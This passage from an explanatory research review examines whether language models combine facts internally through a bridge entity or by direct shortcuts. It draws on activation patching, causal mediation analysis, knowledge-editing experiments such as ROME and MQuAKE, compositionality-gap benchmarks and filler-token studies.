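
"Translation" here has its geometric meaning, a shift in space. As an invented example, suppose Dallas is at (1, 2) and Austin at (4, 3), while Oakland is at (2, 5) and Sacramento at (5, 6). Adding (3, 1) takes Dallas and Oakland to their state capitals. A network that had learned this shift could answer both questions without representing Texas or California.

For each task, the researchers fitted the shift t to 100 examples by least squares, which makes t the average difference between the answer vectors and the input vectors. They then used the remaining examples to measure how closely e(x) + t pointed in the direction of the right answer.

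The better a task fitted a single shift, the less readable its intermediate answer tended to be. In the 3-billion-parameter Llama, the fit accounted for 65% of the variation in readability between tasks (r² = 0.65), and the average r² across the models was 0.66. Khandelwal and Pavlick suggest that a model treats a relation as a basic operation if training has given it a good representation of that relation, and otherwise combines steps.

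This account is plausible, but the result depends on only twelve tasks, three of which are nearly the same task in different languages. When the researchers used Patchscopes to look for the intermediate answer, r² fell to 0.30.

A good fit also doesn't prove that the shift can pick out the right answer. If the vectors for birth years all lie close together, a shift from the average film to the average year will point in roughly the right direction for every film. The fit used only the first token of each answer, and Llama 3 splits numbers into groups of up to three digits. The first token of "1942" is therefore "194", which identifies only the decade. Comparing the fit with a prediction that ignores the film would show how much information the shift carries.

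### What patching adds

To test whether the model uses the intermediate answer, Khandelwal and Pavlick copied activity between tasks that share their first step. For illustration, suppose the model has to give the Spanish word for the opposite of "big" in one run and the German word for the opposite of "hot" in another. If the model uses the intermediate answer, copying the activity that represents "cold" from the German run into the Spanish one should move the Spanish answer from "pequeño" towards "frío". Neither run would produce "frío" on its own, so the model would have to combine the copied concept with the Spanish task.

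They found some of this effect. On average, the score of the combined answer rose by 0.20, and the score of the original answer fell by 0.95. The score of the finished answer from the other run ("kalt" in this example) rose by 0.24. Later layers can therefore use the intermediate concept, but the copied activity also contained either the German answer or something that made the model translate into German.

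The test doesn't cover the clearest example of direct processing, because it needs two tasks with the same first step and no other task in the set goes from a film to its director. The only evidence that the model skips the director is therefore that no director's name was found.

In two tasks about companies and their products, patching had a smaller effect on the examples that looked direct, which fits the researchers' account. But they chose where to patch using examples where the intermediate answer was readable. If the model represented the company elsewhere in the other examples, the patch would have missed it. This is a real concern, because Zahedi and colleagues found that when a model named the capital for a foreign city, its answer looked direct but depended on the country.

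### Several bridge entities at once

A bridge entity may also be hard to find because the model gives some support to several candidates, which Shalev and colleagues call distributional reasoning. In one of their examples, the model is asked for the first letter of the colour of a common banana. They propose that it activates "yellow", "brown" and "green" to different degrees, and that the second step acts on all of them together, giving corresponding support to "y", "b" and "g".

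Each candidate has its own chained route, and the final answer depends on their combined support, so this is neither a shortcut nor a single chain.

Their main evidence is the fixed linear formula that predicts a model's final answer scores from its scores for 117 countries in a middle layer. On average, the country scores predicted the final answers better than the answers' own scores in that layer did. One might expect the opposite if the answers came by an early direct route.

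The formula also worked for invented names, though less well. For international calling codes in Llama 2 13B, it explained 61% of the variation, compared with 86% for real celebrities. The researchers also asked for the colour of real people's favourite fruits, which the training text would rarely mention. A formula fitted to those questions explained 45% of the variation.

Yet none of this shows that the model uses the country to find the calling code. A French-sounding name might support "France" and "33" separately. Shalev's team argue that this kind of explanation is less plausible when a whole set of intermediate candidates is ranked in the same order as the corresponding answers. But if features of the name drive both sets of scores, they could produce the same order in each.

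Researchers could settle this by shifting some of the support from France to Germany without changing the name, then checking whether "33" loses support and "49" gains it. Later experiments, such as the one that swapped the concept "spider" for "ant", showed that replacing the leading concept can change the answer, but they did not test whether the weaker candidates contribute at the same time. Liu's team also proposes that the model uses several paths at once, but they disturbed activity at whole token positions, so they could not separate the candidates.

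### Splitting an effect between two routes

When a direct route and a chained route support the same answer, they form a coherent feedforward loop, a term from research on gene regulation. *A meta-analysis of Boolean network models reveals design principles* defines a feedforward loop as three genes in which the first regulates the second and both regulate the third. The loop is coherent if the first gene's direct effect on the third has the same sign as its net effect through the second. In the Dallas question, Dallas supports Texas, and both support Austin.

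The routes can also conflict. In a question about the capital of the state containing Las Vegas, the chain leads through Nevada to Carson City. If direct associations with Las Vegas favour "Las Vegas" as the answer, they work against the chain, which makes the loop incoherent.

Causal mediation analysis measures the two routes separately. *Causal Mediation Analysis for Interpreting Neural NLP* (Vig, Gehrmann and colleagues, 2020) explains it with the example of a drug that treats a disease but causes headaches. Patients take aspirin for the headaches, and the aspirin also affects the disease, so the drug has a direct effect on the disease and an indirect effect through aspirin. Vig's team applied the same idea to language models, with neurons and attention heads in the role of the aspirin.

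For the Dallas question, let Y(city, state) be Austin's score minus Sacramento's when the prompt names that city and the model internally represents that state. The effect of asking about Dallas instead of Oakland then splits as follows:

total effect = Y(Dallas, Texas) − Y(Oakland, California)

direct effect = Y(Dallas, Texas) − Y(Oakland, Texas)

indirect effect = Y(Oakland, Texas) − Y(Oakland, California)

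The direct effect comes from changing only the city, and the indirect effect comes from changing only the state. Y(Oakland, Texas) cancels when the two are added, so they always sum to the total effect, as *Beyond Surface Structure* (2024) also shows.

Researchers can instead measure the direct effect with California in place:

natural direct effect = Y(Dallas, California) − Y(Oakland, California)

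*Direct and Indirect Effects* (2019) attributes this definition to Judea Pearl, a computer scientist known for his work on causation. The definition suits swap experiments because replacing Texas with California in the Dallas question gives its first term, and running the Oakland question normally gives its second.

The two versions of the direct effect agree if the effects of the routes add up, but they can differ if the strength of one route depends on the other. Vig and colleagues studied gender bias in GPT-2 and found that the direct and indirect effects approximately summed to the total effect, which surprised them because the network is not linear. The effects might not add up in this way for two-hop questions.

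### An example with invented scores

Suppose, using invented numbers, that the request for a capital adds 1 point each to Austin and Sacramento. Representing a state adds 4 points to its capital, and a city in the question directly adds another 2 points to the capital of its state. The probabilities in the table assume that Austin and Sacramento are the only possible answers.

| Dallas question | Austin's score | Sacramento's score | Probability of Austin |
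|---|---|---|---|
| Normal run | 1 + 4 + 2 = 7 | 1 | 99.8% |
| Texas set to zero | 1 + 2 = 3 | 1 | 88% |
| Texas replaced by California | 1 + 2 = 3 | 1 + 4 = 5 | 12% |

After the replacement, Sacramento has a probability of 88%, but the direct route from Dallas still gives Austin 2 points. Sacramento is the more likely answer only because the chained route is stronger, so a successful replacement does not rule out a direct route.

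In a normal run of the Oakland question, Sacramento would have 7 points and Austin 1, a lead of 6. In the altered Dallas question, Sacramento leads by only 2, because it lacks the 2 points that Oakland would have given it and Austin has 2 points from Dallas. The 4-point difference between these leads is the natural direct effect. The total effect is 12 points, so the direct route accounts for a third of it. If we measured the effects in probabilities instead of scores, the direct route's share would be only about 12%, because probabilities hardly change when one answer is already far ahead.

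Setting Texas to zero leaves "Austin" as the top answer, even though the model did use Texas, which supplied 4 of the 6 points by which Austin led in the normal run. Replacing Texas can also leave the answer unchanged when the model uses a chained route. If Dallas gave Austin 5 points directly instead of 2, Austin would still beat Sacramento by 6 to 5 after the replacement.

The same reasoning shows why the strength of an intervention matters. Let c be the chained route's normal contribution and d the direct route's. If researchers set Texas to minus a times its normal activity and California to k times the normal strength, Sacramento wins when

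d < (a + k) · c

An exchange at natural strength, with a = 0 and k = 1, succeeds only if the chained route is stronger than the direct one. In the Haiku experiments, a was 2, and k was 2 for California and Georgia. Under these simplified assumptions, those swaps would have worked even if the direct route had contributed almost four times as much as the chained one. For the three places with k = 8, the direct route could have contributed almost ten times as much. A real network doesn't combine its routes this simply, but the swaps clearly don't rule out a substantial direct route.

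### Backup routes and incomplete replacements

In *Missed Causes and Ambiguous Effects* (2024), Mueller illustrates the general problem with an example from philosophy. Suzy and Billy each throw a rock at a bottle, and either rock alone would break it. A test that removes one rock at a time would suggest that neither mattered, because the bottle would still break.

In a slightly different case, Suzy's rock arrives first, and Billy's would have broken the bottle only if she had missed. This corresponds to self-repair in language models, the subject of *The Hydra Effect* (2023). Self-repair is another reason a model might still answer "Austin" after its representation of Texas is removed.

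Mueller recommends that researchers both suppress a component when it is active and inject it when it is not. In the invented example, suppressing Texas leaves the top answer unchanged, but injecting California shows that the second hop works. He also notes that separate causes in a neural network usually add together, so each tends to have a measurable effect. This effect can show up in the probabilities even when the top answer stays the same, as in the drop from 99.8% to 88% here.

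Even with both precautions, the calculation counts as direct any effect that does not pass through the activity the researchers changed. Suppose the network has no direct route and an intervention removes only half of the Texas activity. Austin keeps 2 of the 4 points that Texas gave it, and the calculation wrongly attributes those 2 points to a direct route from Dallas. Since current tools capture only part of most concepts, measured direct effects will tend to be too large.

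## If one fact in the chain is changed, does the answer change with it?

Swapping "Texas" for "California" inside a network affects only one forward pass, and it works only as well as the tool used to find "Texas". In knowledge editing, researchers change a fact in the model's weights and then ask the two-hop question again, which doesn't require such a tool.

Suppose an edit makes the model place Dallas in California. A model that uses only the chained route should now answer "Sacramento". If the edit instead makes Houston the capital of Texas, this model should answer "Houston". A model that goes directly from Dallas to Austin should answer "Austin" both times, because neither edit touches that association.

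An answer that changes to match the edit is therefore good evidence for a chained route, but an unchanged answer is harder to interpret because the edit itself may be flawed.

### How an edit works

The best-known method is ROME (Rank-One Model Editing), from 2022, which treats the second matrix of an MLP as a memory. The activity that enters this matrix at the last token of a subject, such as "Texas", acts as a key k. The matrix W turns the key into a value Wk, which carries facts about the subject. ROME first finds a value v* that makes the model complete "The capital of Texas is" with "Houston". It then changes the matrix to

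W′ = W + Λ · (C⁻¹k)ᵀ, where Λ = (v* − Wk) / ((C⁻¹k)ᵀk)

Multiplying W′ by k gives exactly v*. The matrix C summarises the keys from a sample of other text, and including it shifts the change away from directions common among those keys.

The edit changes only one layer, and it takes effect only when something close to the key appears there. The Dallas question never mentions Texas, so that key may never appear.

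### A test with edited chains

For *MQuAKE*, Zhong, Wu and colleagues (2023) took chains of two to four facts from Wikidata, a public database, and kept those in which GPT-J could recall every fact. ChatGPT wrote three versions of the question for each chain. The researchers then replaced one or more facts in each chain with false ones that led to a different final answer. They built 9,218 items this way and ran their experiments on 3,000 of them.

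One question is where the employer of WALL-E's creator has its headquarters. Before any edits, the answer is Emeryville, because the creator is Andrew Stanton, who works for Pixar, which is based there. One edit makes James Watt the creator, and another moves the University of Glasgow to Beijing. The correct answer is now Beijing, and to reach it the model has to combine both edits with the unedited fact that Watt worked for the University of Glasgow.

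The wrong answers would also be informative. "Glasgow" would suggest that the first edit carried through the chain but the second did not. "Emeryville" could come from a direct route or from a chain that still starts with Andrew Stanton.

The table gives the results for GPT-J. MEMIT extends ROME to several layers, and MEND trains a second network to produce the weight changes. A multi-hop item counts as correct if the model answers any of its three versions correctly.

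| Editing method | Edited facts recalled | Multi-hop, immediate answer | Multi-hop, chain of thought |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 40.5% | 39.5% |
| MEND | 73.2% | 8.0% | 11.7% |
| ROME | 88.3% | 7.4% | 19.9% |
| MEMIT | 96.2% | 7.0% | 11.8% |

Zhong and colleagues conclude that these methods hard-code a fact without integrating it into the model's other knowledge. The low accuracy alone is weak evidence about direct routes, because it doesn't show what the model answered instead. These methods do well when a question names the subject of the edited fact, and a model that writes out its steps names the subject of each fact. Yet in the last column, GPT-J reached only half its original accuracy after a ROME edit even when it wrote out its steps, which suggests that something else was also going wrong.

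### When the old answer comes back

Ju and colleagues sorted the failures on MQuAKE by type. If a model answered every single-hop question correctly after the edits but still gave the original answer to the multi-hop question, they attributed the failure to a shortcut. This happened on at least one of the three versions of the multi-hop question in 15% to 24% of items, depending on the model and editing method. Other wrong answers were more common, at 39% to 58% of items.

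In items where the model returned the old answer on all three versions, the first entity and the answer also appeared together more often in Wikipedia, on average. But the counts vary so widely that a few items could dominate this average.

The model also gave the correct new answer more often for pairs that are frequently mentioned together. For ROME on Llama 2 7B, the share of items with a correct new answer was 12% overall and 18% among pairs with more than ten joint mentions. The share with an old answer was also higher for these pairs, at 32% compared with 24% overall. If joint mentions mainly strengthened a direct route, we would expect fewer correct updates. The model may instead be better at questions about familiar things.

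Ju's team then tried to erase the shortcuts. For each frequent pair, they found the neurons that contributed most to the answer in all three versions of the question and set them to zero. The share of items with an old answer fell by 0.5 to 9.6 percentage points across all six combinations of model and editing method. The share with a correct new answer changed much less, ranging from a drop of 1.2 points to a gain of 2.7.

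This is weak evidence for direct routes. Removing neurons that support an answer should make that answer less likely, whichever route produced it. And if a direct route had been the only obstacle, removing it should have led the model to give the answer that follows from the edited fact, but this mostly didn't happen.

### Answers that survive without the first relation

Yao, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Knowledge Circuits in Pretrained Transformers*, found that a model can also give the same answer after part of the question is removed. They deleted the words for the first relation and kept the subject and the second relation. For illustration, "The official currency of the home country of Thierry Mugler is" would become "The official currency of Thierry Mugler is". GPT-2 and TinyLlama, a small open model, could still answer these shortened questions. The effect was much weaker in an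 aligned model, one trained further to behave as users want.

Liu and colleagues cite this as a case where models answer correctly after losing the first-hop knowledge, but Yao's team removed only words from the question. The fact that Mugler is French was still in the weights, and enrichment could add "France" at his name even without the deleted words. A chained route could therefore still work after the deletion, as easily as a direct one. The result does show that a model can answer correctly without using the whole question, which is why Biran and colleagues filtered out such questions.

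### Edits that miss the second hop

A model can also keep giving the old answer because the edit was made in the wrong layers. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Locate-then-edit for Multi-hop Factual Recall under Knowledge Editing*, argue that GPT-J retrieves the same fact from different layers depending on where the fact falls in the chain. When a question names Spain and asks for its capital, the model retrieves the fact from early MLPs at the word "Spain", where the usual methods make their edits.

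When a model answered two-hop questions, the logit lens showed that the bridge entity was strongest at the end of the prompt in layers 15 to 17, and the answer in layers 21 to 24. Suppressing the bridge entity in those earlier layers made the answer less probable, partly through MLPs in layers 17 to 21. The second hop therefore seems to use deeper layers that the edit did not change.

If so, edits to the first hop should work much better than edits to the second. Zhang's team tested this with PMET, a later method of the same kind as ROME. GPT-J gave the new answer to 64.3% of questions when the edited fact was the first hop, but to only 2.9% when it was the second. Before editing, it had answered 50.6% of the first group and 41.7% of the second correctly. In the researchers' example, after an edit makes Hartford the capital of Spain, the model can use Hartford to name the mayor of Spain's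 capital, but it still answers "Madrid" when asked for the capital of the country containing Barcelona.

A direct route would give the same answer after either edit. The 64.3% is therefore good evidence that the model used a chained route in many of these questions, but we can infer little about direct routes from the 2.9%. Yet "Madrid" would count as a shortcut under Ju and colleagues' definition.

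Zhang and colleagues then added a second edit in deeper layers. When the edited fact came last in the chain, the share of old answers fell from 41.9% to 24.3% and the share of new answers rose from 6.5% to 33.4%. Many of the old answers had apparently come from a stored copy of the fact that the first edit missed. But the deeper edit used a two-hop prompt, so it may also have trained the model to respond differently to questions worded that way.

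He, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *On the Limitations of Rank-One Model Editing in Answering Multi-hop Questions*, varied the depth more systematically. They used ROME to edit GPT-J at different layers and measured how often it gave the new answer to two-hop questions:

| Edited layers | First hop edited | Second hop edited |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 28.3% | 3.9% |
| 10 | 22.5% | 6.7% |
| 15 | 14.2% | 8.9% |
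| 20 | 3.3% | 10.0% |
| 5, 8, 11, 15, 17 and 20 | 23.3% | 39.8% |

If the model reads the first fact early and the second late, single-layer edits should show these opposite trends. The trend for the second hop is more convincing because deeper edits otherwise worked less well. When the researchers asked about the edited fact alone in different words, accuracy fell from 79.7% for edits in layer 5 to 28.1% for edits in layer 20. In deeper layers, the key depends more on the wording, which probably explains part of this fall.

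### Edits that are too strong

The 39.8% in the last row may overstate the improvement, because when researchers edit the second hop, the entity they insert is also the final answer. If an edit moves the Burj Khalifa to Spain, the right answer to "Which country is the tallest building in the world located in?" becomes "Spain". A crude edit that makes the model say "Spain" too readily would pass this test.

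The six-layer edits were crude, affecting similar subjects that He and colleagues had not edited. In a separate test, the model still preferred the original answer for such subjects in 76.3% of cases after an edit in layer 5, but in only 17.0% after edits in all six layers.

The same fault makes a model fail after first-hop edits. Yao and colleagues changed Thierry Mugler's home country from France to China and asked for that country's currency and capital. The edited model answered "China". An attention head that had extracted the second-hop answer before the edit now extracted the edited entity.

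He and colleagues estimated how often this happens by excluding the inserted entity from the model's possible outputs. After first-hop edits in layer 5, the exclusion raised the number of correct answers from 85 to 121, compared with a rise from 121 to 125 in the unedited model. The edited model had often ranked the right final answer just below the inserted entity, so accuracy without the exclusion understates how often the new fact reached the second hop.

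The possible causes of a failed update therefore predict different answers:

| Cause | After a first-hop edit | After a second-hop edit |
|---|---|---|
| Direct route | Old answer | Old answer |
| Edit only in early layers | New answer | Old answer |
| Edit too strong | The inserted entity | New answer, but also to unrelated questions |

On this test, the best evidence for a direct route is that the model still gives its old answer after the first-hop fact is edited. In Zhang and colleagues' data, GPT-J gave the old answer to 38.4% of such questions before editing, 23.6% after the early edit, and 20.2% after the deeper edit was added. Outright failures of the edit can't explain most of that 20.2%, since the combined method achieved 99.6% on single-hop questions in a related test. But some of these old answers could come from questions whose wording failed to trigger the edit, so 20.2% is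 best read as a rough upper limit on the direct route's share.

### Editing the whole circuit

Newer methods try to change how the model uses a fact as well as the fact itself. *CaKE* (Yao, Fang and colleagues, 2025) trained models on tasks that require the new fact in different parts of a chain. The tasks used temporary attributes to avoid giving away the test answers. For example, one prompt states that Japan is coloured green and asks for the capital of the country coloured green.

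With this training, Llama 3 8B Instruct gave the new answer to 57.3% of MQuAKE items, compared with 17.6% after ROME edits. But the unedited model had scored only 27.0%. The training seems to have made the model better at combining facts in general, so we can't tell from these results which route the model used before.

Zhao, He and colleagues (2026), in *Addressing the Reasoning Gap*, first look for the parts of the network that a question depends on. They compare, for instance, a question about the head of state of Fernando Santos's country with the same question about Lionel Messi's. Each connection e between two components gets the score

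φ(e) ≈ (x_clean − x_corrupt) · average of ∂L/∂x

Here x is the activity passing along the connection, "clean" and "corrupt" refer to the two questions, and L is the loss, a measure of the model's error. The average covers five points between the two runs. The researchers keep the few thousand connections with the largest scores and train only the weight matrices involved, and only on the edited fact.

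In GPT-2 Large, this method reached 50.4% accuracy on multi-hop questions, compared with 35.0% for CaKE and 15.0% for ROME. In a smaller test on the same model, it reached 67.7%, compared with 26.0% for training only the MLPs and 15.1% for training an equal number of random connections. Zhao and colleagues infer that an edit has to change how information moves through the network, not only where the fact is stored.

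The ablation supports this, but it doesn't distinguish the chain from a direct route. The scores identify any connection that affects the final answer, including those in a direct route, so training these connections could weaken an old direct route as well as repair the chain. First-hop edits are more informative, because the training sentence doesn't contain the new final answer and the model has to get it from other knowledge. The published accuracies don't separate first-hop edits from edits to later hops.

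The size of the problem also depends on the model. In Zhao and colleagues' tests, ROME reached 39.0% on Qwen2.5 7B, more than CaKE's 35.4% and not far below the new method's 46.2%. So the near-total failure that Zhong and colleagues found in GPT-J is not a reliable guide to how other models combine facts, even with the same editing method.

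## How well do models combine facts when shortcuts are ruled out?

A model that answers "Austin" may have gone through Texas, taken a direct route or guessed, and an accuracy score counts all three as successes. In *Tracing Knowledge and Reasoning in LLMs*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026) likewise argue that benchmark scores in general can't show whether a right answer came from memorised knowledge or from reasoning. Wrong answers are ambiguous too. A model that answers "Sacramento" may know both facts but fail to combine them, or it may not know which state Dallas is in.

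A useful test has to check that the model knows each fact and make shortcuts unlikely. Results on tests designed to do this range from complete failure to more than 80% success, depending on the subject of the questions, how the model learned the facts and how recent the model is.

### The compositionality gap

Ofir Press and colleagues introduced the usual measure in 2022. It takes the questions for which a model gets both single hops right and asks how often the model still gets the full question wrong:

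compositionality gap = (both hops right, full question wrong) / (both hops right)

If a model knows both facts for 200 two-step questions and answers 150 of them correctly, the gap is 25%. Questions where it doesn't know both facts don't count.

Press's team tested OpenAI's GPT-3 models on questions in ordinary English, many of them about celebrities, and found that the models often failed to combine facts they could recall. According to *Why Knowing Both Hops Is Not Enough* (2026), later studies found that these failures vary between subjects and settings.

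In 2025, Khandelwal and Pavlick measured the gap in newer models, using four of their 18 tasks with 100 examples each:

| Models compared | Gap in the first | Gap in the second |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3, 1 billion and 405 billion parameters | 72% | 39% |
| OLMo 2, 1 billion and 32 billion parameters | 74% | 49% |
| DeepSeek V3 and DeepSeek R1 | 41% | 31% |
| GPT-4o and o4-mini | 49% | 18% |

Larger models have a smaller gap, but the improvement slows down as they grow. The gap didn't shrink at all between the Llama 3 model with 70 billion parameters and the instruction-tuned one with 405 billion. The figures for R1 and o4-mini don't measure latent reasoning, because these reasoning models could write up to 2,000 tokens before answering. Some of the gap remained even then.

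These percentages aren't directly comparable with the 2022 measurements because the questions have a different form. Press's questions state the relations in words, while Khandelwal and Pavlick's prompts leave the model to infer them from solved examples, which can be difficult in itself. For instance, if the examples pair book titles with years, the model has to work out that these are the authors' birth years, not publication dates. Two of the four tasks also don't require chaining facts about entities. One asks for the opposite of an English word, in Spanish, and the other asks the model to add 100 to a number and double the result.

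Averaging also hides large differences between tasks. In the Llama 3 model with 3 billion parameters, the gap ranged from 20% to 100% across the 18 tasks. How often this model answered both hops correctly in a task was uncorrelated with how often it answered the full question correctly (r² = 0.00).

Correct answers reached through shortcuts also count as successes, which makes the gap look smaller than it is. In the 2024 paper with the Scarlett Johansson question, Yang and colleagues checked Press's celebrity questions against Dolma, a public collection of about 4.4 billion training documents. For 85% of the questions, the celebrity and the answer appeared together in at least one document. This was true of all 468 pairs when the question asked for the capital of the celebrity's country, but of only about a fifth when it asked for the country's name in Urdu. When the celebrity and the answer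 appear together, a right answer isn't evidence that the model avoided a shortcut, though the joint mention doesn't prove that it used one.

### Removing pairs that occur together

Yang's team built a dataset called SOCRATES to exclude these shortcuts. They started from pairs of linked facts in Wikidata and dropped the types of chain whose first and last items people often mention together, such as a novel and the creator of its main character. They also added rules for particular relations. For example, if a question asks which country hosted an event in the year someone was born, the answer can't be that person's own country. This rule excludes the Johansson question.

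Some names reveal the bridge entity, so the researchers asked GPT-3.5 Turbo and Claude 3 Haiku to guess the country of a person or university from the name alone, and removed the item if either model guessed correctly. Natalie Portman, for example, stayed in because neither model guessed from her name that she was born in Israel.

Next, the researchers searched about 4.8 billion documents from six training collections. They removed a question if any known name of its first entity appeared in the same document as any known name of its answer. This reduced the set from roughly 100,000 questions to 32,000. Most of the remaining questions had a year as the bridge entity, so the researchers kept only a sample of those, leaving 7,232 questions in total.

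The last filter, which Biran and colleagues had also used, depends on the model being tested. If a model answers the full question correctly, the researchers also test it on one version without the name of the first entity and another without the first hop. If it gets either right, it may be guessing, so they discard the question for that model. They also discard answers where the model writes the bridge entity first.

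They report the share of the remaining questions that a model answers correctly when it knows both facts. This is one minus the compositionality gap, and they call it latent composability. The two best of the 41 models scored as follows in November 2024:

| Bridge entity | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|
| Country | 82.6% | 84.5% |
| Year | 6.7% | 5.7% |
| All types | 8.4% | 7.6% |

GPT-4o's overall score rose to 92.8% when it wrote out its reasoning. It could therefore combine these facts, but in most cases only by writing out the steps.

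The overall scores reflect the make-up of the dataset more than a general level of ability. Of the 7,232 questions, 6,975 have a year as the bridge entity and only 166 have a country. A dataset with equal numbers of each would have given overall scores several times higher. Each model's percentage on the country questions also comes from a small sample of fewer than 166, because it covers only the questions where the model knew both facts.

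When Yang's team built a second dataset with the same mix of question types but without the filters, average composability was about three times as high. But removing pairs of names can't exclude every direct route. A model could learn to map universities directly to national anthems from well-known examples, then apply that mapping to a university that no document mentions together with an anthem. Yang and colleagues suspect that models do well on questions involving countries because training texts often present facts about countries together or already combined.

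Cleaner evidence comes from OLMo 7B, an open model whose training data are public, which let the researchers check that the first entity and the answer had never appeared in the same training sequence. OLMo knew both facts at some point during training, and didn't seem to be guessing, for 110 questions. It answered 13 of the full questions correctly at some point, and in 12 of these cases it had learned the single facts first. The success rate is low, but the result suggests that even a small model sometimes combines facts that it has only seen separately.

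### Teaching models invented facts

Outsiders cannot check the training data of most commercial models. Balesni, Korbak and Evans (2024), in *The Two-Hop Curse*, avoided this problem by inventing facts and teaching them to models through fine-tuning, which is further training on a small set of texts. In one example, Russ is married to Hay, and Hay was born in a city called Showing. The test question asks for the city where Russ's spouse was born.

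The researchers wrote 693 such chains. For 450 of them, the training data included both the single facts and the full question, answered with and without written reasoning, so that the model could learn the task. For the other 243, the training data included only the single facts, each in its own document and in 30 different wordings. The test used the full questions for these 243 chains.

Llama 3 8B Instruct learned the single facts perfectly. It answered most of the two-step questions when it wrote out the steps, but did no better than chance when it had to answer without them. Qwen 2.5 7B Instruct, GPT-4o mini and GPT-4o failed in the same way.

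Accuracy could miss a weak effect, so the researchers also calculated the loss for the two open models:

loss = −log P(right answer)

After learning both facts, the models had almost the same loss on the right city as on a city taken from another question. Even a slight preference for the right city would have lowered its loss, so the models gave it no more probability than any other city.

Llama 3 had some success when both facts appeared in the same training document. This is weak evidence of latent reasoning, because the model can then learn a direct association between "Russ" and "Showing". The model also had some success when the prompt listed both facts among facts about ten other chains. In that case, attention can retrieve both facts from the text, so the model doesn't have to recall either.

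In the 2024 version of their paper, Balesni and colleagues concluded that models completely fail to combine facts they have learned separately, and conjectured that this might be a basic limitation. The 2025 revision, retitled *Lessons from Studying Two-Hop Latent Reasoning*, includes an experiment that contradicts that broad conclusion.

This time, only the first fact was invented. The researchers taught Llama 3 8B Instruct that a fictional person, Nadia Hassan-Virtanen, has Scala as her favourite programming language, then asked it who created her favourite language. The model had to supply the second fact, that Martin Odersky created Scala, from its original training. Across 17 sets of invented facts, it recalled the first fact more than 99% of the time and the second about 65% of the time. Without writing any steps, it answered about 20% of the two-step questions correctly.

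Since the model knew the second fact in only 65% of cases, this means it correctly answered very roughly three in ten of the questions where it knew both facts. It must have combined the two facts, because no text could have linked Nadia to Odersky before the experiment and the fine-tuning data didn't link them either.

Balesni's team call this result surprising and leave the difference unexplained, though they found that the learning rate, the number of passes through the data and the use of different wordings don't account for it. The failure with two invented facts is therefore a poor guide to how models combine facts from ordinary training. The invented fact always came first in the successful experiment, so the result doesn't show whether a model can go from a real fact to an invented one.

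### Chains that pass through numbers

A test from early 2026 uses only real facts but links them through numbers, so the two ends of a chain are barely related. In one question, the model must name the element whose atomic number equals Tesla's age at death. He died at 86, and element 86 is radon. Someone writing about Tesla has no particular reason to mention radon.

Each chain starts with a whole number, such as an age at death, an atomic number or a state's number of seats in the US House of Representatives. That number leads to an element, the state that joined the Union in that position, or the winner of an award in the year 1900 plus the number. Longer chains continue from the state to its motto or flower, or from the winner to a date of birth. A model that always gave the most common answer would score less than 5%. The test also avoids phrases like "the 17th US president", which are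 so common that a model may treat them as another name for the person.

Claude Opus 4.5 answered 99.7% of the single hops correctly, and 96.8% of the full questions when it could reason in writing, so lack of knowledge isn't the main obstacle.

The table gives scores for immediate answers. In the columns marked "filler", the numbers from 1 to 300 come between the question and the model's answer.

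| Model | Two hops | Two hops, filler | Three hops | Three hops, filler |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 46% | 60% | 18% | 34% |
| Claude Opus 4 | 17% | 31% | 5% | 7% |

GPT-4, a model from 2023, scored 9.7% on two-hop questions and 3.9% on three-hop ones in its best setting. No model did much better than chance on four-hop questions. Newer models didn't always do better, since Opus 4 outscored the later Opus 4.5.

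The choice of facts changes the scores considerably. On two-hop questions with better-known facts, Opus 4's score rose from 31% to 52%, while Gemini 3 Pro's fell from 60% to 53%. The 60% is therefore not a general measure of how often Gemini combines facts. Still, GPT-4o scored under 6% on the SOCRATES questions with years as bridge entities, which also pass through numbers. The questions differ, but the contrast suggests that models' difficulty with chains that pass through numbers was not permanent.

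A related set of questions separates recalling two facts from using one result to find another. Some questions asked for a sum, such as the atomic number of uranium plus the age at which Euler died. A model can look up these two numbers in parallel. Opus 4.5 answered 85.7% of these questions correctly and Gemini 3 Pro 89.0%. Harder questions asked for the element whose atomic number equals such a sum. A model can't look up the element until it has added the two numbers, and the scores fell to 7.3% for Opus 4.5 and 36.0% for Gemini 3 Pro.

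Following a chain is also much easier when the model doesn't need to recall the facts in it. When the prompt included tables of all the relevant facts and repeated both the tables and the problem, Opus 4.5 answered every two- and three-hop question correctly and more than 75% of the four-hop ones.

Gemini 3 Pro's reasoning can't be switched off, so the test started the model's reply for it and counted any response that came back with reasoning as wrong. Some reasoning could still have taken place without appearing in the response. This seems unlikely to explain Gemini's scores, because the model failed on four-hop questions, where hidden reasoning should have helped most. Its reply was also limited to 20 tokens, and raising that limit made no substantial difference.

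### What happens over filler tokens

Filler tokens are the same for every question, so they carry no information about the answer. They add positions where the model's existing layers can process information from the question, but they don't add layers. Repeating the question several times helps about as much as adding filler tokens.

Brauer, Mayrink Verdun and Marks (2026), in *Reading Between the Dots*, looked at what two large open models compute at these positions. They used dots, numbers or letters as filler, and in July 2026 reported these improvements:

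| Task | DeepSeek V3 | Kimi K2 |
|---|---|---|
| Add a given number to a recalled one | 54% → 72% | – |
| Add two recalled numbers | 21% → 24% | 27% → 36% |
| Give a letter from a recalled name | 61% → 70% | 69% → 75% |
| Solve a chain of equations | 31% → 61% | 18% → 36% |

Filler placed before the question didn't help. This is expected if the model uses the filler positions to work on the question, because only positions after the question can attend to it.

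The researchers read the filler positions with the logit lens. When DeepSeek added two recalled numbers, the first number was clearest in the early filler tokens and the second in later ones. Their sum appeared in the last layers just before the answer. When the model got the sum wrong, both numbers were still readable but the sum was not. It had recalled the facts but failed to combine them, which is the kind of failure the compositionality gap measures.

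Brauer's team tested whether the model uses this information by copying it from one question to another. At every token, attention layers store keys and values that later positions read. The team took the keys and values stored at one question's filler positions and put them into the model's run on a second question, which added the same number to a different recalled fact. The first question's answer then rose from about 96th to 11th place among the model's candidates, and the model gave that answer in 13% of cases.

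For sums of two recalled facts, transplanting only the 12 positions where the first number was readable produced 93% of the effect of transplanting all the filler. The other 41 positions had little influence. So the logit lens found the numbers at the positions that mattered for the answer. Complete swaps may have been rare because the final position still has direct access to the original question.

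Filler doesn't seem to work like a written chain of thought. In the equations task with filler, the intermediate values appeared in the same order of depth as they did without it, but they were spread over many positions. When the model wrote its steps, each value appeared just before the token where the model wrote it down. This comparison covers one task in one model and rests on average patterns.

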